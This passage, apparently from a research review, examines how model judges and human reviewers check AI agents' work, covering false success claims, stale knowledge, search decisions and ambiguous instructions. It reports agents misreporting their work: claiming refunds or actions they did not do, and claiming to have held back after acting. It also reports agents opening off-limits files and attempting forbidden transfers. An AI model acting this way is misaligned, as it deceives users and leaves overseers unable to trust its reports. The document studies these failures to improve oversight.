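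The same model did far better when it was given every step and told to check each one, catching all 200 of these faults and flagging none of 100 correct conversations. It was much worse at checking the final reply against what the agent had done. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies, and the judge caught one of the promises every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts. The step-by-step judge also did worse on faults that nobody had planted, catching only 6 of 13 faulty conversations when a language model ran the support desk.

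False promises of this kind are common. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, which compares the final state of a database with an answer key. In 36% of the failed conversations, the agent claimed to have done something it had not done, such as issuing a refund. Five model judges were poor at telling these conversations from real successes, apparently because they took confident closing language as evidence of success. The best judge scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on new tasks but did worse when moved between airline and retail conversations.

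Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best judge found 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's conversations contained false claims, compared with nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find only about a fifth of the false claims by flagging 10% of its conversations.

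Newer judges do better on individual turns but still make mistakes over long conversations. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted rule violations in 318 simulated conversations that averaged 16.6 turns. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 91% to 95% of the turns with violations, depending on the industry, but it identified the right rule and gave the right verdict on every turn in only 49% to 57% of conversations. Much of this drop comes from requiring every turn to be right, since a judge that gets 96% of turns right, with independent errors, would get about half of such conversations entirely right. The researchers also made the test harder by selecting violations that another model judge had missed. GPT-5 most often missed violations because it matched the turn to the wrong step of the procedure.

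*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with people. Im and a colleague read 120 conversations from τ²-bench without seeing any automatic verdicts. In 53 of them, the agent made the wrong decision about changing customer data, including 11 in which it made a change that the policy did not allow, such as cancelling an ineligible reservation. Another 55 conversations were entirely correct. The table shows how model judges and a simple rule did on these conversations, with the net detection rate calculated from the last two counts.

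| Checker | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | All wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) | Net detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 51 | 40 | 0.23 |
| Simple rule | 11 | 24 | 2 | 0.42 |

Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the company's policy made it catch every forbidden change, but it also marked most of the correct conversations as failures. The simple rule checked only whether the agent changed data when it should have and left it alone otherwise, so it missed changes with the wrong content. It also relied on the answer key for whether each task called for a change. A company would have to supply that information itself, which could be difficult for requests such as cancellations that are allowed only under certain conditions.

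People also found some of these judgements difficult. Im and the second reader agreed in only 65% of conversations on whether the agent had followed the policy. After they clarified the criterion, they agreed in 74%. A human reviewer who applies a complicated policy may therefore need a second reader.

Cutting the transcript short can cause false alarms. Im tested a model that checked each change before the agent made it, but it received only recent messages, with long ones cut off. In one case it rejected legitimate cancellation and return requests because the excerpt left out the step where the customer had proved their identity. Agents that check their own work have a similar problem. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had six computer-using agents continue tasks in which they had already made a mistake. Without a hint, the agents noticed a problem in 20%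 to 38% of attempts. None completed the task successfully once the screenshot from the original mistake had dropped out of the agent's context.

Better scoring categories may help somewhat. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that structured scoring guides brought judges up to 6.5 percentage points closer to the reference verdicts, but judges of all sizes levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy on hard tasks without an answer key. In *Build, Judge, Optimize*, Herrera and Sheth (2026) split the quality of a grocery assistant's work into separate dimensions and calibrate a model judge against human annotations. Regular maintenance can also help. A customer-service judge at Meta improved over repeated audits.

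Another approach is to check what the agent did as well as what it told the customer. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery agent that serves customers in seven regions. An outside model leads the inspection of the agent's conversations, and a failure counts only after a review of the evidence. In simulated tests, the system's records show whether a refund or cancellation really happened. Over five rounds of retraining on the failures this process found, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. But that share leaves out any failures the inspection missed, so people would still need to read some of the conversations that passed.

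## Stale knowledge: agents that do not look and checkers that trust an incomplete record

Checking an agent's answers against a company's records works only while the records are current. Stale knowledge is information that was true when a model or person learned it, or when it was recorded, but is no longer true. An answer based on stale knowledge can still be well written, follow the instructions and cite a real source.

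Web search could remove much of the advantage that people get from knowing recent news, but only if the agent checks whether something has changed. Few requests mention the fact that needs checking, so they rarely prompt the agent to search for it.

### Deciding when to search

In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the raid, and ChatGPT denied that it had happened. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (CJR, 2026) argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time and attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and slows the answer, so companies use automatic routing to decide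 which questions need it. More news coverage was also available by the second test, so the two results are not fully comparable.

A model could search whenever a question might concern events after its knowledge cutoff, but models often get their own cutoff wrong. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for the point at which their accuracy dropped. Grok-4's knowledge ran until late 2024, as its developer had stated, but the model gave a cutoff of November 2023. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years earlier than the test indicated. Placing the cutoff too early should make a model more cautious about recent events, but GPT-OSS-120B declined to answer only 32% of the questions about events after its measured cutoff, even though it was instructed to admit when it didn't know.

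Some answers depend on the date even though nothing in the question suggests it. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024. A safety officer who works with the European rules would probably notice the omission, but a manager who asked because they didn't know the limit would not.

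### The same change, asked about directly and indirectly

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, separate an agent's ability to find a change from its ability to realize that it should look for one. For example, the Bayeux Tapestry Museum is closed until October 2027. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about the museum, it searched, found the closure and changed its recommendation. But when they asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, it suggested the museum as an afternoon stop without checking whether it was open.

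The test uses public figures who have died or whose terms of office have ended. The computer scientist Tony Hoare, for example, died on March 5, 2026. The direct question is whether he is alive. The indirect question is which veteran British computer scientists, outspoken about early flaws in programming languages, could write a new foreword for a book. The agent fails if it recommends inviting Hoare, though it may mention him.

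An agent might leave Hoare out by chance, so the researchers needed questions on which it would reliably name him if it did not know he had died. They took 2,078 deaths and 751 ended terms of office from Wikidata, a public database, all dated after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs. A language model wrote five indirect questions about each event. The researchers then turned off search, asked each agent each question three times, and kept a question for an agent only if the agent recommended the person all three times. From these they drew up to 200 questions per agent for each type of event, with at most one per event.

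They tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. Six ran with their own company's search system, and all eight ran in a shared set-up with a single search tool. The table shows the median fall in accuracy from direct to indirect questions, in percentage points.

| Event and search system | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
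| Deaths, company's own search | 40.5 | 27.5 |
| Deaths, shared search | 42.5 | 21.8 |
| Ended terms of office, company's own search | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Ended terms of office, shared search | 13.0 | 8.2 |

The medians hide large differences between models. At high effort and with its company's own search, GPT-5.4 fell only from 100% to 92% on deaths, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.5% to 69%. The falls on terms of office may be smaller because models treat officeholders as likely to change and so check them more often. The search logs support this explanation.

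In those logs, which cover the shared set-up, most failures on questions about deaths came from agents that did not search or searched only for unrelated things. Such agents accounted for at least 75% of these failures in 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort. On questions about terms of office, a median of 50% of failures came from agents that never asked directly whether the person still held the post. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search on 68% of the questions about deaths, even though its instructions gave the date and its knowledge cutoff and told it to search before answering anything time-sensitive. When it ran at least two searches, it got 79% right, close to the other models.

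Higher effort helped almost entirely by making agents search. Among the seven models tested at both effort levels in the shared set-up, higher effort reduced failures in which the agent made no relevant search by an average of 28.9 points on deaths, and accuracy rose by 28.1 points.

The test overstates how often ordinary requests go wrong, because it includes only questions that the agent would reliably get wrong without search. Accuracy on its indirect questions is best read as the share of those mistakes that search prevents. Deaths and changes of office are also among the easiest changes to look up, so accuracy on direct questions might be lower for an obscure rule or a small hotel.

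Because agents answer direct questions with high accuracy, a simple automatic follow-up could ask whether each person named in an answer is alive or still in office. In 62 of 200 answers, Claude Opus 4.7, using its company's search at high effort, recommended someone who had died. If it checked those people as accurately as it answered the direct questions overall, it would miss only about two of the 62 mistakes. Phukan and colleagues did not test such a follow-up. Every direct question in their study also concerned a real change, so they did not measure false alarms, such as reports that a living person had died.

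Checking every assumption could become a lot of work, since each replacement the agent suggests needs checks of its own. Phukan and colleagues propose prioritizing facts that are likely to have changed or that matter greatly to the answer. This would still miss some indirect consequences. If a drought drives animals away from a wildlife reserve, an agent planning a safari could confirm that the reserve is open and still recommend a disappointing trip. A local guide would probably know the animals had left, but the tourist who approves the itinerary might not.

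### Stale answers after a search

Search results can also mislead an agent that does look. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked a model with web search on August 8, 2026, whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. The model searched once, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

The study uses 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended. Using OpenAI's own web search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered from snippets alone (the short previews in a list of results) 53.6% of the time. In a controlled test of seven model configurations, answers based only on snippets were stale 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the agent opened a page and cited it. This is a correlation, since the questions on which agents stopped at snippets may have differed from the others. Another test supports the idea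 that reading the page matters. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers put that page in its prompt.

A human reviewer could have caught many of these errors by opening the cited page. When Walters and colleagues asked models to name a source, 27 of the 33 citations for stale answers led to a page that contradicted the answer. But the PayPal citation led to an old article on the company's own website that supported the stale answer.

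An agent may also be reading an old stored copy of a page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested four AI search services on 90 web pages each. Anthropic's service gave 20 stale answers, compared with 3 control answers that failed to match the reference copy when they should have. The differences for Google, OpenAI and xAI were too small to show whether their services had the same problem. A reviewer who reads only the agent's quotation sees the same old text, and would need to open the live page to see the current version.

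Outdated documents can make a model abandon a correct answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. It asked models for the current answer, then asked again with one document that stated the old guidance. A Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and a Qwen model changed 37%. When instructed to follow the document, they changed 66% and 75%. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given one old document.

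Putting a date on the old document made little difference, but stating when its guidance stopped applying worked much better. Qwen2.5-72B then followed the old guidance while it was valid and rejected it afterwards in all 50 cases. People who maintain a company's documents can therefore help an agent more by marking a policy as withdrawn than by dating it. They can do this before anyone reviews an answer, but only if someone knows that the policy has ended.

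### Checkers with an incomplete record

Companies can also give a model judge a list of which documents have replaced which, so it can reject answers based on old ones. These lists often have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice a replacement that is missing from the list when the documents themselves provide good evidence of it.

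The study used RFCs, the numbered documents that define many internet standards. The RFC Editor records when one RFC replaces another, which provides a reliable answer key. For example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the standard for sending email in 2008. An answer that cites RFC 2821 would be wrong for a question about 2010 but right for one about 2005.

For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote a faulty answer that cited the old standard after its replacement. They matched it with three correct answers: one that cited the new standard, one that cited the old standard for a date when it still applied, and one that cited a different old standard that a newer document had updated without replacing. A judge that rejects every old document would catch the faulty answers but also reject the correct answers that cite old standards. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B did roughly this, catching 42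 of 48 faulty answers but also rejecting 43 of 48 answers that were correct for their date.

The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, without any sentence that stated the replacement. In some versions they also saw a line from the official record about the cited document. Shah and colleagues then removed half of the replacements from this record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. They counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as the reason.

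With a complete record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, about as many as a simple lookup would. The next table shows their results on the 24 faults that the incomplete record could not reveal. Its last two columns count false alarms on the 48 standards that a newer document had updated without replacing.

| Judge | Caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the faulty record | Caught with the faulty record and a warning | False alarms with the faulty record (of 48) | False alarms with the warning |
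|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Every judge caught fewer faults when it had the faulty record than when it had no record. For example, Gemini and Claude spotted from the texts that RFC 2821 had been replaced, but passed the answer once the record listed the standard as in force. The result held when the researchers removed a second random set of replacements, half of which were also in the first set.

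This has a similar effect to the errors that models share in paper review. When Gemini judged from the texts, its judgements were largely independent of the record, and it caught 43 of the 48 faults. With the faulty record it caught 25, while a lookup in the same record would have caught 24. A company that paid for both would have caught one more fault than with the lookup alone.

The judges usually gave no sign of a problem. All 23 of Gemini's misses with the faulty record were passes without comment. The reply format was part of the reason. When Shah and colleagues let judges report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, but Claude never did, and GPT-5.5 and Gemma rarely did. Changing the record's wording from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" raised Gemini's catches only from 1 to 6.

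Warning the judges that the record might omit replacements restored nearly all of the lost catches for three of them, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma improved much less. False alarms also returned to roughly the level seen when the judges had only the texts, which suggests that they went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing the two kinds of evidence case by case.

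The warning is worth including only if the record is incomplete enough. It raised Gemini's recall on the missing replacements by 87.5 percentage points and its false alarm rate on updated standards by 12.5 points. If a record lacked only 5% of replacements, overall recall would rise by about 4 points, less than the increase in false alarms. The warning would improve the net detection rate only if the record lacked more than about 14% of replacements. This rough figure assumes Gemini would behave the same if the record had fewer gaps. It also counts only the correct answers most likely to cause false alarms, so the true threshold is probably lower.

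Shah and colleagues do not know why the judges followed the record. Relying on an official-looking list is reasonable when nothing suggests that it has gaps, and a person might do the same. The evidence is also narrow, because it covers one collection of technical standards and the judges saw abstracts instead of full documents. New RFCs often repeat their predecessors' titles and abstracts, which made many replacements easy to recognize. When the titles differed, Gemma caught only 2 of 15 replacements from the texts, while Claude caught 7 and GPT-5.5 caught 13. Contract amendments may look even less like the agreements they change.

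Judges can also make the opposite mistake and disregard information they should follow. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to mark by the reference. When the replacements were random answers of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it rejected answers that matched the new reference but contradicted what it had learned. A judge could similarly reject a correct answer after a company updates its answer key. But the study is weak evidence that current judges would resist a genuine update, because its references were deliberately false, GPT-5 lost less than three points, and facts that change quickly caused the least trouble.

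### Evidence on human checkers

Neither *BlindToChange* nor the replaced-standards test included human reviewers, so the claim that people would have caught more of these errors is inferred from what they might know. More direct evidence shows that people do catch stale answers, but it gives little information about how many they miss.

In the largest exercise, journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers about the news from AI assistants, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). About a fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, which include both invented and outdated information, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In examples reported by Gizmodo, ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death, and Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC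 article to say that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way.

The conditions favoured people, because the journalists were checking claims about news, their own field. They could notice an error about a dead pope without looking anything up, and could check the date of the BBC article. But the study treats their judgements as correct, so it can't measure their recall or false alarm rate. It also gives no separate figure for stale answers.

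Legal research is a closer comparison with the replaced-standards test. Before relying on an earlier case, lawyers must check that a later court has not overruled it or limited its force. Most use a citator, a database that flags such cases. The publishers of three of the main citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, employ legal editors to read later decisions and label how they treat earlier ones.

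These records have serious gaps. LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019) describes a 2018 study in which the law librarian Paul Hellyer compared three citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. He examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one citator had labelled the later case as treating the earlier one negatively. All three labelled the treatment negative in only 53 pairs. By Hellyer's own reading of the opinions, Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. Each citator mislabelled at least one of the four cases in the sample that the US Supreme Court had overruled, and one citator mislabelled three.

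In Hellyer's study, a careful reader went back to the opinions and found errors that professional editors had made. But those errors were also made by people, and a lawyer who checks only a citator won't catch them. The sample also leaves out any negative treatment that all three services missed, so their real error rates could be higher.

Language models also miss some decisions that no longer stand. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested models on 239 of the case pairs from Hellyer's data, asking how the later case treated the earlier one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model at sorting the pairs into broad categories, recognized 21 of the 30 cases in which the earlier decision no longer stood. This 70% recall is not directly comparable to the similar record of the better citators, because the model was given the relevant paragraphs, whereas an editor has to find them among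 all later decisions. The editors' error rate also covers less serious kinds of negative treatment.

Some lawyers have better information than a general database provides. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool for public defenders whose library contains earlier briefs and internal alerts about overturned cases. The tool's developers decided against searching case law alone, partly because about 7.8% of lower-court decisions are later reversed on appeal. A defender who reads the alerts could catch an outdated case that an agent had cited. An agent with access to the same alerts might catch it too, so the defender's advantage comes from having the alerts.

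There is less evidence about programmers. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) summarizes research showing that models recommend outdated library functions even when safer alternatives exist, mainly because of the age of their training data. For *ReCode* (2025), five students with a background in software checked whether generated code used the updated function. They were cleaning a dataset and already knew which change to look for, so this doesn't show how often a programmer would spot an outdated function in ordinary work. Many libraries print a warning when code calls a function that their developers plan to remove, so running the code can alert a programmer or an agent that doesn't know about the change.

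Ordinary users also notice some stale answers. In *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of how people use a chatbot when dealing with disinformation, participants pointed out outdated or incorrect replies. The study does not show how often people notice such errors.

### Which reviewers could notice

An editor who had read Tony Hoare's obituary would object to inviting him, but one who knew only his work would probably think it an excellent suggestion. Following the news would help an editor catch a famous person's death, but it would help much less with an amended internet standard or a museum closure in another country.

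People often ask for an itinerary because they don't know the region, or for a list of possible speakers because they don't know the field, which makes it hard for them to check the answer. They could still catch stale information by looking up a museum's opening hours or opening the agent's sources, but they would first have to suspect a problem, which the agents in *BlindToChange* failed to do. A checklist for confirming that each place is open and each person is available would help a reviewer with no special knowledge, but an agent could follow it too.

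A compliance officer who checks answers against a list that omits a recent amendment will probably approve the old rule, as a model judge would. The officer could avoid this by reading the new rule or asking the agency that issued it. The replaced-standards test could measure how often people do this if it gave lawyers or engineers the same documents with and without the faulty record.

A reviewer's experience can help or hurt, depending on when they acquired it. Doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack, even when the heart still pumped normally. Ahmed and colleagues list this among the recommendations that were later withdrawn or narrowed. A cardiologist who follows current guidelines should question an agent that recommends beta-blockers for every such patient. A doctor who learned the old rule and missed the change may confidently approve the recommendation,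 because it matches what both the doctor and the agent learned.

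## Ambiguous instructions: work that is finished but is not what was meant

An agent with current facts can still do the wrong job if it misreads the request. Suppose a manager tells an agent to "finalize the letter to the supplier". The manager may want the agent to correct the letter and save it, or to send it. If the agent sends the letter when the manager wanted to read it once more, the supplier receives an offer that the manager had not approved, even if every sentence in the letter is accurate.

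"Finalize" is ambiguous because it has at least two reasonable readings. An instruction can also leave out information the agent needs. Either problem can affect the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (what it should work from) or the constraints (what it must not do).

| Gap | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Finalize the letter" could mean save it or send it | The manager attaches the letter and doesn't say what to do with it |
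| Context | "Use the latest prices", when two price lists have the same date | The manager doesn't mention a price list |
| Constraint | "Check with legal if necessary" | The manager doesn't mention that legal must approve every offer |

### What each kind of gap does

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these gaps separately in *AM-BENCH*. They adapted 48 office and software tasks, such as writing a report from a website's access logs, and prepared seven versions of each. One version specified everything, and the other six each had one of the gaps in the table. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees), for a total of 20,160 runs.

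They scored every run against the full instructions, including any part the agent had not seen. Completion means the agent produced the required result by the required steps, and compliance means it kept to the intended constraints.

| Version of the instructions | Completed | Complied | Both | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not given |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
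| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0. When the constraint was missing, agents finished slightly more often than with full instructions, but no run both finished and complied. Unclear context cut completion by 51.3 points. Agents also used the most computing in this case, probably because they spent time comparing possible sources.

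Completion fell partly because some agents sensibly stopped to ask what the manager wanted. Nobody answered their questions, so these runs usually counted as unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under full instructions. This raised completion under unclear goals by 15.4 points, which was still about 42 points lower than under full instructions.

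The fall in compliance probably overstates the effect of simply omitting a constraint. In one task, the agent had to find three meeting times and draft an invitation. The full instructions told it not to open certain protected files, and the tool descriptions warned that those files were private and unnecessary. The version with the missing constraint dropped both warnings and also told the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opened the files was therefore following a suggestion as well as breaking a rule it had not been given. The study has no human comparison, and a new employee with the same instructions might have opened them too.

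### Why a broken rule is hard to see

When a task's goal is unclear, the agent tends to stop because it doesn't know what to produce, and the reviewer may find an empty folder or the wrong kind of document. An unclear constraint gives the agent no reason to stop, so the reviewer often finds exactly the document the manager wanted.

In the access-log task, the reports did not show whether the agent had followed the access rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced twelve reports, six from the full instructions and six from the version with an ambiguous constraint. All twelve were byte-for-byte identical, but the agent had broken the access rules in five of the runs, including one with the full instructions. One of the five had retrieved both internal records and secret security material.

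A person who read only the reports would have no reason to treat any of them differently, so the net detection rate would be zero. The reviewer would need to see a log of what the agent opened and know that those files were off limits. To a reviewer who didn't know this, the log would look like a record of thorough work.

### Asking, assuming and noticing nothing

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can ask about it, or state an assumption and carry on. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied how often research agents do either. These agents search for sources and write long answers with citations. The researchers took questions from three existing test sets and removed details such as the place or period, precise technical terms, and the kind of answer the user wanted. The table shows what three agents did with the vaguest versions of the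 questions from two of these test sets.

| Agent and test set | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools, ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DR Tulu, DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools, DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
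| Tongyi DeepResearch, DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Answers to the vague questions covered much less of what the original question required. DR Tulu's average score on ResearchQA fell from 0.79 to 0.29. The answers still looked sound. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, vague questions did not significantly change the share of cited documents that supported the claims.

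In one example, the full question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. Without the mention of tonsil surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score halved. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because nobody could recover the missing detail from the shortened question, but the agent could have asked which patients the user meant.

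For three of the four kinds of vague question, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that did not notice the vagueness. A plausible explanation is that agents noticed it mainly when the question was especially hard to interpret. Stating an assumption should still help the user see when it is wrong, but the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that displaying assumptions does not guarantee a better check.

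Agents that act on websites ask more often, although the rate varies widely between models. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 44 users, who described 74 tasks in their own words to nine computer-using agents. When the task was to find information, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of runs (23.0% and 11.8%). When the task was to do something, such as book a stay or send an email, the share ranged from 2.8% for Grok 4.6 to 53.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In many of these runs, the agent was asking for confirmation because the user had requested it. Agents asked a question in 78% of runs in which the user wanted to review the action first, compared with 16% when the user told them to act.

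How often an agent asks for clarification depends on the harness as well as the model. In Huang and colleagues' test, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs where the instructions had a gap, while agents in the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. An organization could therefore change how often its agent asks without changing the model.

Agents seem to notice missing information more easily than ambiguous wording. In the same test, they asked about missing goals more than twice as often as about ambiguous ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AGENTABSTAIN*, which used pairs of tasks in which one was sound and the other had a defect that should have made the agent refuse or ask. An agent got credit only if it handled both correctly. Across 17 models, the average score was about 51% when the defect was a missing detail and 39% when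 it was an ambiguous action. "Finalize" is an ambiguous action, and an agent that reads it as "send" has a complete instruction and no obvious reason to stop.

Agents that held back did not always explain why. Across all eight kinds of defect in Liu and colleagues' test, agents correctly refused or asked in 59.9% of the defective tasks. In another 17.8%, they left the action undone without clearly refusing or asking, so the user might not realize that anything was wrong. In 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have held back, which is especially bad for a reviewer who reads only the agent's final message.

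### Safety by luck

A misreading doesn't always cause harm, so an agent can build a good record through luck. Suppose an agent always reads "finalize" as "send", and 20 of 100 managers only wanted their letters saved. In 15 of those 20 cases the letter has no email address, so nothing goes out. The managers see five mistakes, and the agent appears to be right or harmless 95% of the time. If someone connects the agent to the company's address book, the same misreading will send 20 unwanted letters per 100 requests.

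Liu and colleagues saw an extreme version of this, which they call accidental safety. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 in tasks where they should have held back, and failed only because the simulated account had too little money. A reviewer who checked the balance afterwards would have found nothing wrong. Reviewers have to look at what the agent attempted, as well as what happened, to catch this kind of failure.

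Repeating a task can also show when an agent complied by luck. When a constraint was ambiguous, Huang and colleagues found that 55.6% of combinations of task, model and harness complied in at least one of three runs, but only 36.7% complied in all three. About a third of the combinations that complied at least once broke the rules on another attempt at the same task, so one compliant run is weak evidence that the agent understood the rule.

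### The requester and the hired reviewer

A manager who tells an agent to "finalize" a letter knows whether that means saving it or sending it. A hired reviewer who sees the same instruction and a message confirming that the letter was sent may approve the work, because sending is a reasonable reading. The reviewer's independence from the model does not help, since neither knows what the manager meant. A careful reviewer could notice the ambiguity and ask the manager, but the agent could have done that before sending the letter.

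The same applies to the answer about tranexamic acid. A surgeon who had asked about tonsil operations would see within a paragraph that the answer was about the wrong patients, but a reviewer who had only the shortened question could check every citation and find nothing wrong.

Wen and colleagues observed real users making this kind of correction. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used DR Tulu for two weeks with questions from their own work. They checked each answer against what they had expected and, if it fell short, rewrote the question until they were satisfied. In 176 of 203 rewritten questions, the last version contained information that the first had lacked, most often about the scope of the question.

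These users could evidently tell that an answer was not what they wanted and describe what they wanted more precisely. But the 203 cases include only questions that they chose to rewrite, so the study does not show how often they accepted an answer to the wrong question. Three people are also too few to represent users. Claude Code users rejected 39% of proposed plans, and many of those rejections may be corrections of this kind, made before the work starts, but the figure does not separate misreadings from other objections.

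Li and colleagues compared a requester with an outsider more directly, although their requesters were simulated. After each run, the model playing the requester rated its satisfaction, and a separate model rated the result as an outsider. The researchers tested how well each rating separated successful actions from failed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The requester's rating scored 0.62 and the outsider's scored 0.56. On information tasks, the requester's rating correlated with the measured result at 0.59, compared with 0.33 for the outsider's.

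With the complete original instructions instead of the users' own wording, the outsider's score rose to 0.65 on actions and its correlation rose to 0.56 on information tasks. This suggests that part of its disadvantage came from what users had left out of their requests. However, the comparison favours the simulated requester, which had the original instruction that defined success. A real person's idea of what they want is often less complete.

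Two people also rated 990 of the results as outsiders, without looking at the original instruction. Their ratings agreed more closely with the outside model judge's (weighted kappa of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated requester's (0.37 and 0.44), as one would expect if the missing information matters more than whether the reviewer is human. The study does not report how well the two people's ratings tracked success, so it can't show whether they or the models were better checkers.

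A requester who knows what they meant also needs to see what the agent did. When an action had failed by the original standard, the simulated requester still believed it was done in 56% of runs after reading the agent's reply, but in only 27% after also seeing what had changed on the website. In some of these "failures", the user had asked for a draft and the agent had rightly stopped, but in others the agent had misreported the outcome. The manager in the letter example should therefore check the sent folder as well as the agent's message.

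A requester's standard can also shift. One simulated user wanted to hire a freelancer but told the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending an offer. Two agents prepared the offer and stopped, as instructed. The automatic checker marked both as failures. The user gave one agent five out of five and the other two out of five, apparently marking the second down because the hire had not gone ahead.

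The best reviewer for constraints may be a specialist rather than the requester or a general validator. The manager may have left out the rule about legal approval because they had never heard of it. Someone in the legal department would know the rule, and a security officer would know which files the agent should not have opened. This is an inference from who holds the information, since none of these studies compared specialists with requesters.

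### Teaching agents to ask

Training can make agents better at asking questions before they act. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions for a coding agent. They removed some of the information from real bug reports and had a model play the user, answering questions from the full report. They then counted how often the agent's fix passed the project's tests.

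The training rewarded questions that were specific, not repetitive, and asked for information missing from the report. It also rewarded questions that the user could answer and that sought the kinds of information an earlier experiment had linked to successful fixes, especially error messages. "Share the stack trace" (the program's own record of where it failed) is a good request by these standards. "What is the middleware execution order?" is a bad question because most people who report a bug don't know the answer.

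| Questions before the work | Tests passed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
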